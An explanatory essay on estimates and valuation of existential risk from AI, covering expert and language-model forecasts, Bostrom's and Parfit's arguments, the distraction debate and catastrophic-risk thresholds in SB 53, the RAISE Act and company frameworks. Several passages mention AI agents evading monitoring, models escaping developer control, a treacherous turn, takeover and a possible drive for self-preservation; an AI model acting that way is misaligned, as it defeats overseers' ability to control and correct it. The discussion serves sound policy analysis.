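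Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event that used nearly the same question as Grace and colleagues' first one. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend and answered more than two years after the researchers, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference each of these explains.

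Even among experts, concern about AI is linked to other beliefs about it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can switch off a system that misbehaves. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence.

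Sceptics might not worry more if they read more, because people who already worry have more reason to read about the subject, and some of them make a career of it. Field's sample was also small. About one in ten of the people he emailed replied, and only about ten of those who replied were safety researchers. His respondents agreed more about what to do than about how bad things would get. About 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

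Differences in values seem to explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. On existential risk, opposing guests disagreed mainly about what would happen and what would cause it, and seldom about present facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and broadly agree about what AI can do now, but they differ over how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to appear as they have for other technologies, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance.

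Podcast guests are not a fair sample of experts, and what they say in public may not be what persuaded them. Still, the finding is encouraging in one respect, because evidence can in principle settle disagreements about causes and forecasts, though in practice it has been slow to do so. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments for four months during the 2022 tournament, and neither side materially changed the other's views.

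The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. The best question would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point.

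The study also used a strict definition, counting only extinction or a collapse that left the world with a tiny population or economy for at least a million years. A permanent machine government with a booming economy would not have qualified, so people who expected this outcome could have given a low estimate while being just as worried as the concerned group.

### Whose forecasts came true?

Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked much sooner than forecasts of extinction, so one could give more weight to the extinction forecasts of whoever predicted AI's abilities best. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the 2022 tournament's forecasts with what happened. Language models scored much higher than expected on three standard tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. For example, superforecasters had given the actual MATH result a probability of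 9.3%, and experts had given it 21.4%.

In July 2025 AI performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across the three tests and the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress, superforecasters much more than experts.

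This is a good reason to distrust a low estimate of extinction risk that relies on slow progress, but a weaker reason to adopt a high one, because predicting what a machine can do is different from predicting what it will do to people. In Carlsmith's argument, for example, the arrival of capable systems is only the first of six premises. Raising its probability from 65% to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would increase his estimate from about 5% to about 8%.

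In a survey after the tournament, forecasters estimated the chance of human extinction if AI able to replace human labour fully arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who took part had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. On the new assumption, their median for human extinction by that date rose to 1%, while the experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%. Assuming faster progress therefore raised both groups' estimates, but the experts' estimate was still six times as high. For extinction by 2200, the figures on the same assumption were 3% and 7%, so part of the disagreement seems to be about when the danger would come. The two surveys worded extinction slightly differently, so the comparison between them is approximate.

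Accuracy on other subjects doesn't show which side is right either. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 tournament questions whose outcomes were known, including questions about climate technology and weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy on these short-term questions and their views on long-term risk.

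### The answers of 241 language models

On 6 November 2026, Kauk put Grace and colleagues' first question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer to this question, which combines extinction with disempowerment, was 10%. The middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. When the models also had to choose the most likely cause from a list of four, they chose loss of control over AI in 88% of their answers.

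This agreement is less impressive than it would be if each model had worked out its answer separately, and Kauk doesn't regard the answers as independent judgments. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, which may include the researcher survey and articles about it, and then adjust what the models will say on sensitive subjects. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Averaging 241 answers can cancel much of their random error, but it can't remove an error that the models all picked up from the same sources.

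Two patterns are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with a typical model's answer rising from 7% at the lowest prices to about 13% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer gave much the same best guess but a higher upper limit for the plausible range. Kauk considers whether the more capable models might be drawing on some knowledge of their own abilities, but concludes that his results do not show this. Newer models also agreed with one another more closely without giving higher estimates, as one would expect if they shared more training data. One way to test whether models are repeating published estimates would be to train one without them and see whether it still answered 10%.

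## How much more should existential harm count, and where do laws draw the line?

Two people who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% can still disagree about how much to spend on preventing it. One may think losing the last hundred million people would be about as bad as losing any other hundred million. The other may think it would be worse than all the earlier deaths in the disaster combined, because nobody would be born afterwards.

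### Parfit's three outcomes

Derek Parfit compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Bostrom quotes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion. If all of civilisation's possible history were a single day, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second.

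Bostrom put a number on what extinction would destroy. Suppose the Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, and each person lives for a century:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

If a safety project lowers the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, its expected benefit is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, which is 100 million lives. By this calculation, the project is worth as much as preventing every road death in the world for most of a century, even though it will almost certainly make no difference.

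The estimate leaves out space travel and minds that run on computers. Including both, Bostrom arrives at 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He writes that even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His own figures give a result ten billion times larger than that, but both results are so large that the error doesn't affect his argument.

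From this, Bostrom derives a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Suppose a government can either prevent a disaster that would certainly kill a billion people, or cut the chance of existential catastrophe from 5% to 4.9%. Under maxipok, it should cut the chance of existential catastrophe, unless the disaster would itself raise that chance by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Bostrom offers the rule for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and accepts that there are other moral aims.

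### Objections to the calculation

In his sum, Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whether or not the person already exists. He makes these assumptions for simplicity and does not defend them.

People with person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, so they reject counting possible lives in this way. On this view, extinction would take nothing from the 10¹⁶ people, because they would never exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. If only the deaths matter, killing the last 1% of people is about a ninety-ninth as bad as killing the first 99%, which reverses Parfit's ranking.

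Parfit found a difficulty for such views. Suppose a policy uses up the world's resources and leaves people poor two centuries later. It also changes who meets whom, so different people are born. Nobody in the poorer world would have existed without the policy, so if their lives are worth living, it has made none of them worse off. The simplest person-affecting view therefore can't explain what is wrong with the policy. Many of its defenders make an exception for lives of terrible suffering, which they think are bad to create. Someone who makes that exception could regard a permanent and brutal dictatorship as much worse than painless extinction.

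Other critics distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous value. Richards and colleagues compare it to Pascal's wager, which holds that it is rational to believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs every other consideration. Bostrom's values are finite, but they are large enough to have much the same effect. Richards and colleagues observe that people do not set priorities this way. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, but governments spend relatively little on preventing an impact because the chance is so low. They do spend something, though, and in 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

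Astronomers can estimate the asteroid risk from craters and surveys of the sky, but no comparable evidence exists for AI. Bostrom argues that this makes very low estimates hard to trust. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the real risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the original estimate. But the same doubt applies to the benefits of safety work. Nobody can tell whether a particular project lowers the risk by one in 100 million or raises it by the same amount, for instance by making people overconfident. Distrust of tiny probabilities is therefore a good reason to ignore very small claimed reductions in risk, but not to ignore a risk of several per cent.

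Thorstad objects in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that the people most worried about extinction have the least reason to expect an enormous future. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. If it survives this one, it can expect to last about 1/r centuries, including this one. If r is 10%, that is ten centuries instead of Bostrom's ten million. By Bostrom's count, ten centuries contain only 10¹⁰ lives, so the one-in-100-million reduction in risk is worth 100 lives instead of 100 million. Even removing this century's risk completely would add only one century's worth of value, because the same risk would return in the next.

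The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 10% this century and then falls to one in 100,000 per century, the survivors can expect humanity to last about 100,000 more centuries, and the same reduction is worth about a million lives. Some defenders of Bostrom's calculation expect such a fall because a superintelligence with good aims could protect people from other dangers. But the risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century, and stay there, to produce anything like his original figure. Thorstad doubts that anyone has good evidence for this, and the arguments that AI is very dangerous don't provide it.

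### People now alive

These objections do not apply to the deaths of people who already exist. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a 1% chance that everyone dies amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Even the superforecasters' 2022 median estimate of 0.38% amounts to about 31 million.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could justify large government spending on existential risks. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $13 million. The United States has about 340 million people, so lowering the chance that they all die by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth about $4.4 trillion, without counting people in other countries or future generations. But it is hard to find a programme that would achieve this. The argument also requires the danger to be fairly near, since a catastrophe in 2100 would kill few people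 alive today.

Concern for people now alive makes preventing extinction a priority, but not the only one. The AI experts' 2022 median estimates were 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction, which leaves roughly 9% for catastrophes with survivors.

| What counts | Expected loss from catastrophes with survivors | Expected loss from extinction | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, if a tenth die in a catastrophe with survivors | 74 million | 246 million | Extinction counts about 3 times as much |
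| People now alive, if half die in a catastrophe with survivors | 369 million | 246 million | Catastrophes with survivors count 1.5 times as much |
| Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, if a tenth die and humanity recovers | 74 million | 300 trillion | Extinction counts about 4 million times as much |

Someone who cares only about people now alive could reasonably put more effort into preventing recoverable catastrophes than into preventing extinction. Existential risk outweighs almost everything else only if the far future also counts.

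### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and company heads signed it. The statement gave no probability and did not mention permanent disempowerment. It also did not mention future generations, so someone with a person-affecting view could have signed it.

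Critics replied that such warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the warnings a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted to focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and loss of privacy. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords also warned against letting exaggerated fears distract policymakers, but did not rule out catastrophic risks.

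Richards and colleagues support some research on extinction but object to making it a global priority, because they think that would take resources from work on jobs, cybersecurity, privacy and biased decisions. They argue that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers have limited time, and people tend to pay attention to whatever others are discussing.

Swoboda and colleagues examined four ways in which talk of existential risk might distract from present harms. It might increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy, help companies steer discussion towards the future, or lead politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. They found little evidence for any of these. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives in other industries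 have long influenced policy, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco companies did. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept there could be some trade-offs. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Attention to present harms may have grown since 2023, but their evidence doesn't rule out that it might have grown faster if nobody had been talking about extinction.

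An experiment can address that problem by showing warnings to some people and not to others. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) did this in three online studies with 10,800 people in total. All three ran in the United States, and the second also ran in Britain. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about existential threats from AI. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

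The table gives the average effect of reading the existential headlines compared with reading nothing. A dash means the researchers did not report that measure for that study.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
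| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happens | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, only the two effects on existential harm and the +0.18 remained statistically significant. The −0.42, which the critics would expect, narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger third study. In every group in that study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

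This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about the competition that worries Richards and colleagues, because a person can rate two dangers higher at once, but a government can't spend the same money on both. The participants were also not legislators or research funders.

Warnings of extinction may be a poor way to win support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. They argued that talk of extinction had not produced sustained public action, whereas harm to jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern. The paper came out before the break-in at Hugging Face and the resignations and warnings of 2026.

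### Where the two aims meet and conflict

Some measures help with both kinds of harm. If AECL had had to report each suspected overdose promptly, hospitals might have learned sooner that the Therac-25 was dangerous. Reports of AI agents evading monitoring could likewise alert people to a much worse danger. Independent testing, whistleblower protection and limits on what agents can access also help with both. Richards and colleagues expect nearly everyone to agree on keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. They also see immediate benefits in research on detecting manipulation by AI.

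Other measures may reduce one kind of risk but worsen the other or leave it unchanged. Governments could stop companies from releasing powerful models for anyone to download, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. But Richards and colleagues warn that such limits could make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and abusive text from training data, which may reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent a takeover. Work on one problem also takes engineers' time away from the other.

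The conflict is greatest for work that is useful only if a superintelligence arrives, such as methods for controlling one. It is much smaller for work on the agents companies already use, because those agents can do ordinary damage now and studying them may show how more capable systems would behave.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Legislators have mostly avoided deciding how much more existential harm should count. American laws on the most powerful AI models define "catastrophic" risk to include harms far smaller than anything Bostrom had in mind.

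California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have provided expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

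New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same thresholds, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the two laws as similar in focus. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the earlier American bills set the threshold at 100 deaths.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, sets a lower threshold than 50 deaths. CSIS reports that a "serious incident" can be the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Companies have ten days to report a death and two to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But a low threshold does not guarantee that companies will report incidents.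 LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May 2026, perhaps partly because the scope of the duty is unclear.

Companies have also proposed thresholds. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals to governments, recommends defining catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. It focuses on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, partly because harm from these would be "difficult to reverse". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safety policy, set a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

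In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, exceeded California's thresholds, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

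| Rule or proposal | Deaths or injuries | Damage | What the threshold decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | Which risks developers must assess and manage |
| RAISE Act | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | Which risks developers must assess and manage |
| EU code of practice | One person | No fixed sum | Which incidents companies must report |
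| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | In line with SB 53 | In line with SB 53 | Which risks governments should make developers test for |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Thousands of people | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Which abilities the company tracks and guards against |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion | When a court may block a model |

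None of these texts has a separate category, with stricter duties, for a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, so a model that might kill 51 people falls into the same legal class as one that might kill everyone. Some do mention permanence. Anthropic uses it to choose which risks its framework covers, and the EU code lists effects that are hard or impossible to reverse among the features that can make a risk "systemic".

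A low legal threshold is practical because a law that covers disasters killing more than 50 people also covers extinction, without anyone having to prove that extinction is possible. Regulators can count deaths and financial losses, but a judge would struggle to estimate the value of humanity's future. A low threshold also covers smaller disasters, which may give warning of larger ones.

The drawback is that developers don't have to take greater precautions against greater harms. SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death. Reports can't help after an existential catastrophe, so the law's protection against one depends on the plans that companies write beforehand. The companies largely decide how cautious those plans should be.

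Thresholds based on deaths and property damage in a single incident may also miss a bloodless takeover, or gradual disempowerment in which each step is legal.

Anthropic's draft bill raises a further problem because a system might give the government no evidence of imminent danger before what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge could do so anyway, but the bill would not require the judge to give more weight to an irreversible loss.

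Anthropic has reason to fear a broader government power to block models. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, and a government that could block any model by citing a risk of extinction might use that power against companies it disliked. Hashim reads the draft as Anthropic protecting itself from such treatment. But in June Anthropic had also proposed exploring licences for the independent evaluators who check models, and its October draft would let those evaluators certify themselves.

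Legislators have also dropped a measure aimed directly at loss of control. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions of the models and developers it covers. The law does not require the department to review the definition of catastrophic risk.
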